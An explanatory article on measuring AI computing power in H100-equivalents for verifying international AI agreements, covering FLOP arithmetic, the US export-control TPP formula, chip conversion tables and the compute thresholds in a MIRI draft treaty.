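# Counting AI compute in H100-equivalents to verify agreements on AI development

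## Why count computing power to check an AI agreement?

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity for calculation that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who draft possible international agreements on AI often define the limits in terms of compute. A common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses an AI chip's speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. An agreement might cap how many H100-equivalents a country may own, leave unmonitored, or use for AI research, and someone would then have to check that the country stayed within the cap.

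Checking matters because a state that slows its AI development alone may lose ground to others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, even when everyone faces the same dangers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better by cooperating, but each has reason to defect when neither can rely on the other. Reliable verification lets states safely sign agreements that they otherwise could not. The same paper gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which followed the development of new methods for verifying missiles. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese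 and Western researchers, suggests that verification could likewise widen what China and the United States can agree on.

No agreement with a compute limit is in force, although the politics of AI moved quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety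 (EconoTimes 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the end of that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a general pause but wants, among other things, a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. This limit is a waiting period, which would last 60 to 90 days under the proposed law, according to Parekh (2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

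### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. They mostly multiply and add very large tables of numbers. A single multiplication or addition of non-integer numbers is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation.

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP measures work done, much as kilometres measure the length of a journey, while FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations per second. A slow chip can do as much work as a fast one if it runs for longer, so a rule about the total operations in a training run and a rule about the speed of a data centre restrict different things.

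The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Real workloads run well below this peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Their figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model makes attempts and learns from their scores, they assumed 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

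With these pieces, anyone can turn a number of chips into an amount of training. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the work comes to:

10,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.30 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Utilisation is the least certain number in that calculation. Over the same 90 days, the chips would do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 15% utilisation and about 2.7 × 10²⁵ at 35%. An inspector who had counted every chip and knew the exact dates would still be unsure of the total by more than a factor of two, unless the company also let the inspector measure utilisation.

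Peak speed also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers coarser and, usually, arithmetic faster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which is twice its 16-bit peak. (Both are dense rates, which exclude a further doubling that chip makers quote for calculations that skip zeros.) If the company in the example could train at 8 bits with the same utilisation, it would perform 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations with the same chips. Those operations may not be worth as much as 16-bit ones, but a treaty that mentioned FLOP/s without specifying precision would be ambiguous by a factor of two.

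### Training, experiments and serving users

AI companies use their chips for training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well, and for inference, which is running a trained model to produce outputs such as answers to customers' questions. Before a final training run, a company also tests ideas at smaller scale, trains models it never releases, and uses existing models to write synthetic training data for new ones. R&D compute is the compute used for all of this development work, including the final run.

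The final training run accounts for a small part of the compute used to develop a model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending, and because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final run probably accounts for a larger share of the operations than of the money. Even so, unless the correction were very large, a rule that covered only final runs would miss most of the computing used to develop a model.

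Inference can also be part of AI R&D, as when a model writes synthetic data or an AI agent writes code for its own successor. Whether inference counts as R&D depends on its purpose, which is much harder to determine from a chip than the chip's speed. Inference also affects how capable a model is in use. Late in 2024 OpenAI released a "reasoning" model, which spends extra compute working through a problem before it answers. On certain benchmarks, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed ten times as much training compute to do as well. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.) Training FLOP is therefore a weaker guide to what a model can do than it was a few years ago, which is one reason to monitor the whole fleet of chips.

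### Why look at chips?

A government would like to know what its rival's AI models can do and how the rival intends to use them, but neither is easy to inspect. Intentions can change after a treaty is signed. An algorithm is an idea, or a file that someone can copy in seconds. Even with full access to a model, researchers cannot yet interpret its inner workings well enough to prove much about it to another party.

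Chips are physical objects, and the usual case for starting with them rests on five properties of compute: it is necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, sets out these properties.

Computing power is necessary because nobody has found a way to build the most capable models without a great deal of it. According to the Board, the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Computing power is also detectable, because large amounts of it need buildings, cooling and electricity. OpenAI, for instance, reported using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each installed H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so the 10,000 chips in the example above would draw about 14.5 megawatts, less than 1%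 of OpenAI's total. A cluster that could carry out that one training run would therefore be much easier to hide than a national fleet, which would be very hard to conceal.

Chips are excludable, meaning that one party can keep them from another, which it cannot do with an algorithm that has leaked. An agreement could therefore be enforced by withholding chips. Excludability also makes chips a source of tension, since some countries already restrict their export. The Board adds that a developer can get around location-based controls by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Chip production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. An agreement would therefore need the cooperation of relatively few firms, and a manufacturer's records could be used to check what its customers declare.

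The remaining property is quantifiability. Inspectors can count chips, look up their speed and memory, and see how they are connected. The H100-equivalent depends on this, but the arithmetic of utilisation and numerical precision suggests that the property is weaker than it sounds, because the work chips do is harder to quantify than the chips themselves.

Two developments could weaken the whole case for counting compute, and Harack and colleagues plan for both. First, developers may become able to spread the training of a large model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to watch small sites as well as large ones. Second, algorithms may improve rapidly, so that a given quantity of compute yields much more capable AI. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would then grow more permissive every year unless the parties kept lowering it. Harack and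 colleagues still favour verification through compute because AI has to run on some hardware, whatever algorithms it uses.

Counting chips is only part of verification. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the developer claims, and must also establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Their paper covers only operations that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Many of the technologies it describes do not exist yet or have never faced a determined adversary. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Experts disagree more widely about security features inside the chips themselves. The estimates the Board cites range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.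 Counting chips is a more modest and achievable task, which partly explains why so many proposals start with it.

### Stock, spending and the R&D share

An agreement could limit a party's stock of chips, the compute it uses over a period, or the part of that compute that goes to R&D. These quantities can differ a great deal for the same company.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using chips totaling 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. This is the company's stock of computing power on a given date. Measuring how much it used over a year requires a unit that includes time, the H100e-hour, which is one H100-equivalent in use or reserved for one hour. (The training run in the example, at 10,000 chips for 90 days, took 21.6 million H100e-hours.) A fleet of 1.74 million H100e available all year would provide 15.2 billion H100e-hours. But Epoch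 estimates that OpenAI began 2025 with only about 384,000 H100e. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, the year's total was about 7.9 billion. For a company growing this fast, calculating annual use from the year-end stock would overstate it by a factor of about two.

The R&D share depends on what the chips are doing. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute $5 billion to R&D, which suggests that nearly three-quarters of the company's compute went to development. A company could keep its stock and total hours fixed and still speed up its research by moving chips from serving customers to R&D. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies use all their compute for inference for a time, to stop them from improving their models. The number of chips need not change under such a rule, so inspectors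 would need evidence of how the chips are used, which is harder to get than a count.

Whichever quantity the parties choose, they need a common unit, because AI companies use different kinds of chips. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with a combined rated 8-bit speed equal to that of 470,000 H100s. Newer Nvidia chips are faster than the H100, and a single GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. If a treaty capped each side at 100,000 chips without specifying the type, a party that bought GB200s would have nearly four times the rated speed of a party that bought Trainium2s.

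## What does one H100-equivalent measure?

The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) legally defines the H100-equivalent relative to the H100 SXM, the version of the chip made for large servers. It expresses that chip's capacity in two ways, as 989 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers or as a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. Scher and colleagues chose speed because they think it matters more than a chip's other properties, including its memory, and they chose the H100 because other people already used it as a unit.

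For an H100, both numbers describe the same speed, so the "or" makes no difference. For some newer chips, they produce different results, in one case by more than a factor of two, and the draft's definitions do not specify which number applies.

### How 989 becomes 15,824

TPP is a score that the US government uses to decide which chips need an export licence. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the agency in the Commerce Department that runs export controls:

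TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In one such step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C). The formula has a 2 in it because chip makers' datasheets count the step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion steps per second with 16-bit numbers, and doubling that gives the advertised 989 TFLOP/s. Anyone who starts from a datasheet can skip the doubling and simply multiply the advertised rate by the number of bits:

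989 × 16 = 15,824

The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 4-bit number by a 16-bit number counts as 16 bits. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

Multiplying by the bit length makes different precisions comparable because it cancels the speed a chip usually gains from using fewer bits. The H100's 8-bit score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the same as its 16-bit score apart from rounding. The Bureau gives a similar example for its threshold of 4,800, which a chip can reach with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip's formats produce different scores, the highest score counts.

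(The digits 15,824 also turn up in the MIRI draft with another meaning. Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of 16 × 989 = 15,824 TFLOP/s, and the draft uses a cluster of that size as a threshold. The match is a coincidence of sixteen bits and sixteen chips.)

Both the Bureau and the MIRI draft leave out sparse rates, the higher speeds that makers quote for calculations that skip zeros. These rates depend on the data as well as the chip, and the gain over dense rates varies between designs. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 671 TFLOP/s for dense 16-bit work on Amazon's Trainium3 chip and 2,517 for sparse work. NVIDIA lists 4-bit rates of 35,000 TFLOP/s dense and 50,000 sparse for its new Rubin chip. Counting sparse rates would double the Trainium3's TPP but raise the Rubin's by only 43%, although neither chip would be any faster at dense work.

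### From export thresholds to a unit of account

US officials have had to replace a score of this kind before. They used to rate computers by "composite theoretical performance", a count of millions of theoretical operations per second. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials from four departments concluded that this measure had not kept up with changes in computer design. It failed to distinguish specialised vector computers, which mattered more for national security, from machines built with cheap, widely available microprocessors. Its replacement, adjusted peak performance, still appeared in the 2023 rules for general-purpose computers.

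The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls specific to AI chips in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, the 2022 test combined a chip's arithmetic speed with the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which had slower links but roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. A year later, the Bureau closed this gap with a test that ignored link speed and used TPP and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuitry in square millimetres. The strictest controls applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density was high enough. Lighter controls covered chips with lower performance density if their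 TPP was at least 2,400, and some with a TPP of at least 1,600.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new rules. ChinaTalk counts 1,495,352 H20s as 223,658 H100-equivalents, so each H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents. That implies a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. Within two years of the first controls, Nvidia had twice adapted its products to what the rules measured. A treaty that counted in H100-equivalents would give chip makers the same incentive.

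TPP is used to set thresholds for single chips, but adding up the scores of many chips also makes it a unit for counting total compute. US licensing instructions, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, already require applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in an export item. They also provide for TPP allocations per country. Dividing such a total by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents.

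Analysts adopted the unit because it is easier to picture than a number with eighteen or more zeros. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, divides each chip's TPP by about 15,800. It counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. This floor is just low enough to include the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021, and the H20 falls below it. Nearly 1.5 million H20s would therefore add nothing to a total under Dean's definition, whereas ChinaTalk counts them as almost half of China's legal purchases from foreign makers.

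Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares 8-bit rates instead. Epoch explains that major AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to run and train models. ChinaTalk follows this method. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, also compares 8-bit rates but measures them against a newer Nvidia chip, the B300.

| Definition | Speed compared | Yardstick | Special rule |
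|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16-bit rate, or TPP | H100: 989 TFLOP/s, or TPP of 15,824 | None for choosing between the two |
| Dean | TPP | H100: about 15,800 | Leaves out chips below a TPP of 4,000 or a density of 4 |
| Epoch AI | 8-bit rate, floating-point or integer | H100: 1,979 TFLOP/s | None |
| ChinaTalk | 8-bit rate, floating-point or integer | H100, as for Epoch AI | None |
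| IFP | 8-bit rate | B300 | Counts a B300 three times over if users can exploit its 4-bit speed |

### What ten chips count for

The next table converts ten chips under each approach. All rates are dense and in TFLOP/s. The TPP column shows each chip's highest score among the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats, as the export rule requires.

| Chip | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | TPP | H100e by 16-bit rate | H100e by 8-bit rate | H100e by TPP |
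|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | ~148 | ~296 | ~2,370 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 (in GB200) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia B300 (in GB300) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.79 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 4.04 | 8.84 | 8.85 |
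| Google TPUv7 | – | ~4,550 | ~36,400 | – | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 10,672 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 20,136 | 0.68 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | ~750 | ~1,500 | ~12,000 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Some rows are more reliable than others. The Rubin and Trainium figures come directly from the manufacturers. The B200 and B300 figures are the rack speeds listed in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, divided by the 72 chips in each rack. These racks use Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, in which each chip is rated 10% higher than when sold on its own, according to Epoch AI. A standalone B200 would therefore count as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The TPUv7 row is calculated from Epoch's statement that the chip performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100.

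The H20 and Ascend values in the table are calculated backwards from analysts' estimates, assuming that each chip's 8-bit rate is twice its 16-bit rate. The H20 value comes from ChinaTalk's total, and the Ascend 910C value comes from IFP's estimate that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C. ChinaTalk's totals imply 0.77 for the 910C, almost the same as the 0.76 in the table. This suggests the arithmetic is right, but both figures describe the chip's theoretical performance.

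### Where the definitions disagree

Epoch AI says the choice of precision usually makes no difference, because peak speed tends to double each time the number of bits halves. Most chips in the table follow this pattern. The exceptions are the B300, the Rubin and the Trainium3, all recent designs, so the choice of precision is likely to matter more as they replace older chips.

The Rubin is the clearest case. Compared with the B200, its 16-bit speed is 1.6 times as high, but its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are 3.5 times as high. The three calculations for a single chip are:

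- By 16-bit rate: 4,000 ÷ 989 = 4.04 H100e
- By 8-bit rate: 17,500 ÷ 1,979 = 8.84 H100e
- By TPP: (17,500 × 8) ÷ 15,824 = 8.85 H100e

NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these chips. Its rated speed is 160 million TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 162,000 H100e, and 700 million TFLOP/s at 8 bits, or about 354,000 H100e. The difference is 192,000 H100e, half of OpenAI's fleet at the start of 2025 by Epoch's estimate. Under the MIRI draft's definition of the unit, an operator could defend either figure, even though everyone would agree on the number of chips.

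Whether a past forecast looks too high or too low also depends on this choice. In April 2025, Dean expected the Rubin chip to reach 6,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, roughly six times the H100's speed. The finished chip is about four times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, which makes the sixfold forecast 50% too high. Measured by 8-bit speed or TPP, the chip is nearly nine times an H100, which makes the same forecast about a third too low.

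A 16-bit count would miss almost all of the gain from upgrading Amazon's Trainium2 chips to Trainium3s. The Trainium3 has nearly twice the 8-bit speed of the Trainium2 but practically the same 16-bit speed. If Amazon replaced the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at its Indiana campus with the same number of Trainium3s, the campus would go from 472,000 to 475,000 H100e by 16-bit speed, an increase of less than 1%, but from about 460,000 to 890,000 H100e by 8-bit speed. A developer that trained its models with 8-bit numbers would almost double its usable peak speed.

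The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 but the same 8-bit rate. The two chips also match at 16 bits, but the B300 is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits, which raises its TPP to 60,000. How much that extra speed matters depends on how people use the chip. In December 2025, IFP knew of no frontier company whose training of large models benefited from 4-bit arithmetic. When running models, older chips could already get part of the gain by storing a model's numbers in 4 bits and calculating in 8. Nvidia now publishes a 4-bit rate specifically for training on the Rubin, so practice may change. IFP therefore estimated the US advantage over China in AI computing power produced in 2026 both ways. Assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the advantage was 21 times using 8-bit rates and 49 times using 4-bit rates.

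The H100 cannot calculate in 4 bits, so a purely 4-bit definition of the H100-equivalent would have no H100 rate to divide by. Dividing a new chip's 4-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate would count a less precise 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one. If the Rubin's sparse 4-bit rate were used in this calculation, one chip would count as 25 H100-equivalents, six times its value by 16-bit rate.

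TPP can be ambiguous for chips that support TF32, a format in which each number takes up 32 bits in memory but the chip uses only 19 of them when it multiplies. AWS lists the Trainium2's speed as 667 TFLOP/s for both TF32 and 16-bit numbers. Counting TF32 as 19 bits would raise the chip's TPP from the table's 10,672 to 12,673. Counting it as 32 bits would double the table's value to 21,344, or 1.35 H100e. The technical notes in the 2023 export rule refer only to the bit length of the inputs and do not mention TF32.

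Treaty drafters could remove most of this ambiguity with a sentence or two. Scher and colleagues' draft already has such a rule for the total number of operations in a training run. Inspectors would count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A training run with 2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would count in full, so a developer could not halve its total by switching to lower precision. The draft has no matching rule for speed, but it calculates a cluster's capacity by adding up the TPP of its chips, which suggests that TPP should prevail. An annex with an agreed conversion ratio for each chip model would be clearer still, and the parties could add new chips as they came out.

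For a count made today, the 8-bit rate arguably best reflects how leading companies use their chips. TPP under the "highest score" rule is the more cautious choice for a treaty, since it would account for a chip built mainly for 4-bit work even before anyone had established how useful such work was. However, it would overstate the capacity of a party whose developers never used 4-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit rate alone is a poor choice now because it reflects almost none of the improvements in a chip like the Trainium3.

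### Why an H200 counts as one H100

The H100 and the H200 have the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, but different memory. According to IFP, the H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the H200 has six of a more advanced kind, which raises capacity from 80 to 141 gigabytes. The TPP formula and the 16-bit and 8-bit rates measure only arithmetic, so the extra memory doesn't affect the count under any of these definitions.

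The H200 is still better than the H100 at running models, a task in which chips often wait for data from memory. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but, by ChinaTalk's account, is arguably better at serving users. Dean switched from TPP to memory bandwidth when estimating how many AI agents a company could run. Scher and colleagues exclude memory from the unit and limit it separately.

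### A rating on paper

Each definition starts from the chip maker's specifications, so nobody has to run the chip. The export rule uses the theoretical maximum, which it takes to be the highest rate the maker claims in a manual or brochure. A chip in a warehouse therefore counts as much as one running around the clock, and a fleet that achieves 15% of its peak speed counts as much as an identical fleet that achieves 35%. Epoch AI calls its measure an "imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper".

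An inspector who can identify a chip model can look up its value in H100-equivalents without access to the owner's software or data. But the count then depends on a document from the chip's maker, which may have an interest in the result. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds. If they don't, China's total in H100-equivalents is too high. Under a treaty that capped H100-equivalents, makers would instead be tempted to publish low ratings, because their customers could then own more chips. Independent speed tests on a few sample chips could expose a rating that was too low.

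The electricity needed per H100-equivalent (H100e) varies by chip. Epoch AI estimates that an installed GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, which works out to about 830 watts per H100e, compared with 1,450 for an H100 and about 1,330 for a Trainium2. Inferring a site's capacity from its power supply therefore requires knowing which chips it contains.

A total in H100-equivalents can also grow faster or slower than the chips' capabilities. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold.

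A total in H100-equivalents is also not a count of physical H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the global stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped only 4 million H100s and H200s outside China up to October 2025. Most of the remaining compute came from newer Nvidia chips and other companies' chips.

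Even the number of physical chips can be misread if the parties do not agree on what counts as one chip. Huang also spoke of 6 million "Blackwell" GPUs, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI points out that each Blackwell package contains two dies and that Huang was counting dies, so there were 3 million packages. The ratio of 2.53 applies to a whole package, so 3 million packages equal 7.6 million H100-equivalents. Mistakenly applying the ratio to each die would double the total to 15.2 million.

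## How do proposed agreements set limits in this unit?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a person or company keep AI chips totaling up to 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) without telling any inspector. A larger group of chips is a "covered chip cluster" and may operate only in a facility that its government has declared to the treaty's technical body and opened to monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, which they would then update at least every 90 days.

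Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same job. Home internet connections are slower than this speed threshold, so the rule would not cover ordinary computers just because they are online. The rule covers three standard eight-H100 servers in one building but not two, which come to exactly the limit of 16 H100e. A single Nvidia GB200 rack, with 72 chips, counts as about 182 H100e, more than eleven times the limit.

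The draft also has a memory test, because the H100-equivalent doesn't measure memory. A group of chips is covered if its total memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent but has 141 gigabytes, so an owner could keep only nine of them outside the system. Scher and colleagues added this test to make it harder to split an illegal training run across many small sites.

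The choice of precision matters a lot for a limit this small. An owner could keep three of Nvidia's Rubin chips if inspectors counted by 16-bit speed, but only one if they counted by Total Processing Performance (TPP). Three Rubins have about 1.7 times the 8-bit speed of 16 H100s. Counting by TPP, the stricter method, is probably what was intended.

The cluster rule does not limit how many chips a country may own. A government could hold a million H100e in declared facilities and comply fully. The draft does let the treaty's executive council, which would start with the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips made each year, but it gives no figure for the cap.

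### From a number of chips to a training time

The draft separately limits the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run:

- **Up to 10²² FLOP:** developers may train without reporting anything.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the government must report the run in advance and provide the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only training methods from an approved list.
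- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** the draft prohibits the run, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP for post-training:** the draft prohibits further training on this scale for models that already exist.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what leading developers were already using to train models when Scher and colleagues wrote. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The treaty would let people keep using those models. Many of them are free to download, so the treaty could not take them back. The lower limit on post-training is there to try to stop anyone from improving them much.

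The limits on chips and on operations fit together through a simple formula:

training time = FLOP ÷ (number of H100e × 989 trillion FLOP/s × utilisation)

At 50% utilisation, 16 H100e perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and would take four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training, which doubles the speed of an H100 and cuts the time to two years. At that speed, reaching the reporting threshold of 10²² takes 7.3 days. The next table uses the 16-bit rate, so 8-bit training on H100s would halve every entry.

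| Computing power | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 64 H100e | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year | 500 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 34 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 50,000 H100e | 7 minutes | 67 minutes | 11 hours | 234 days |

The post-training limit, shown in the 10²³ column, is a weak spot. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach it in 146 days, or in 73 days with 8-bit numbers. It would probably take longer, because reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, uses chips less efficiently. At 10% utilisation, 8-bit post-training would take a full year. Even so, a small, patient group could break the post-training limit on hardware the treaty allowed it to keep, while breaking the main ceiling on the same machines would take several years.

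The calculation also assumes a single cluster. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, working together with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ in about a week with 8-bit numbers. The draft makes this illegal no matter how slow the connection between the sites is, because chips that share a job count as one cluster. It also bans research into training methods that would make this practical. Inspectors would still have to discover that a hundred separately owned clusters, each lawful on its own, were working together.

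### Is 16 too low?

One reader of MIRI's proposal objected that the limit was far too strict. The largest training runs then took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would need about 1,981 years to match them, which is longer than any ban would have to last. (The table gives 2,000 because the reader rounded the H100's speed up.) The reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, at which such a run would take about 50 years even if better algorithms cut the necessary computation tenfold.

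The arithmetic is right, but the treaty's limit is meant for a different goal. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the reader's figure is 500 times higher. A cluster of 64 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, or in six months with 8-bit numbers, so raising the cluster limit to 64 would make the training ceiling much easier to break in secret. The disagreement is about how much training is dangerous. A treaty that banned only runs larger than today's biggest could safely leave much larger clusters unmonitored.

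Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can predict the scale at which a new model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. They also wanted a cluster limit that would not affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Developers could still experiment below 10²² FLOP, where models have so far appeared harmless.

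A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their legal limit is far below the size they expect anyone to find reliably, and they say it might have to drop to 8. They suggest that governments could start with the largest sites, declaring those above 100,000 H100e within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. A phased start would help inspectors, but it would also give a government more time to hide chips.

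A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is reasonable for a treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, provided that the parties treat it as a rule about what owners must declare. They may not detect every undeclared cluster just above that size.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario written to recommend a less restrictive deal called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and the world delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030.

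Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, divides the agreement into three parts. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is possible because nearly all the designers and factories are in the two countries or in places under their strong influence. Manufacturers would ship only to licensed customers, with auditors from both sides watching. The governments would then trace existing chips through customer records and the visible signs of large data centres. The scenario's estimate is that about 1.5% would remain unaccounted for. Finally, the governments would move the chips they had found to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side could inspect.

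Plan A would use H100-equivalents mainly to show that nearly all chips were in whitesites. The main restriction is a ceiling on what AI systems can do, which both countries raise together at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling pauses at roughly the level of the most gifted humans so that researchers can use systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

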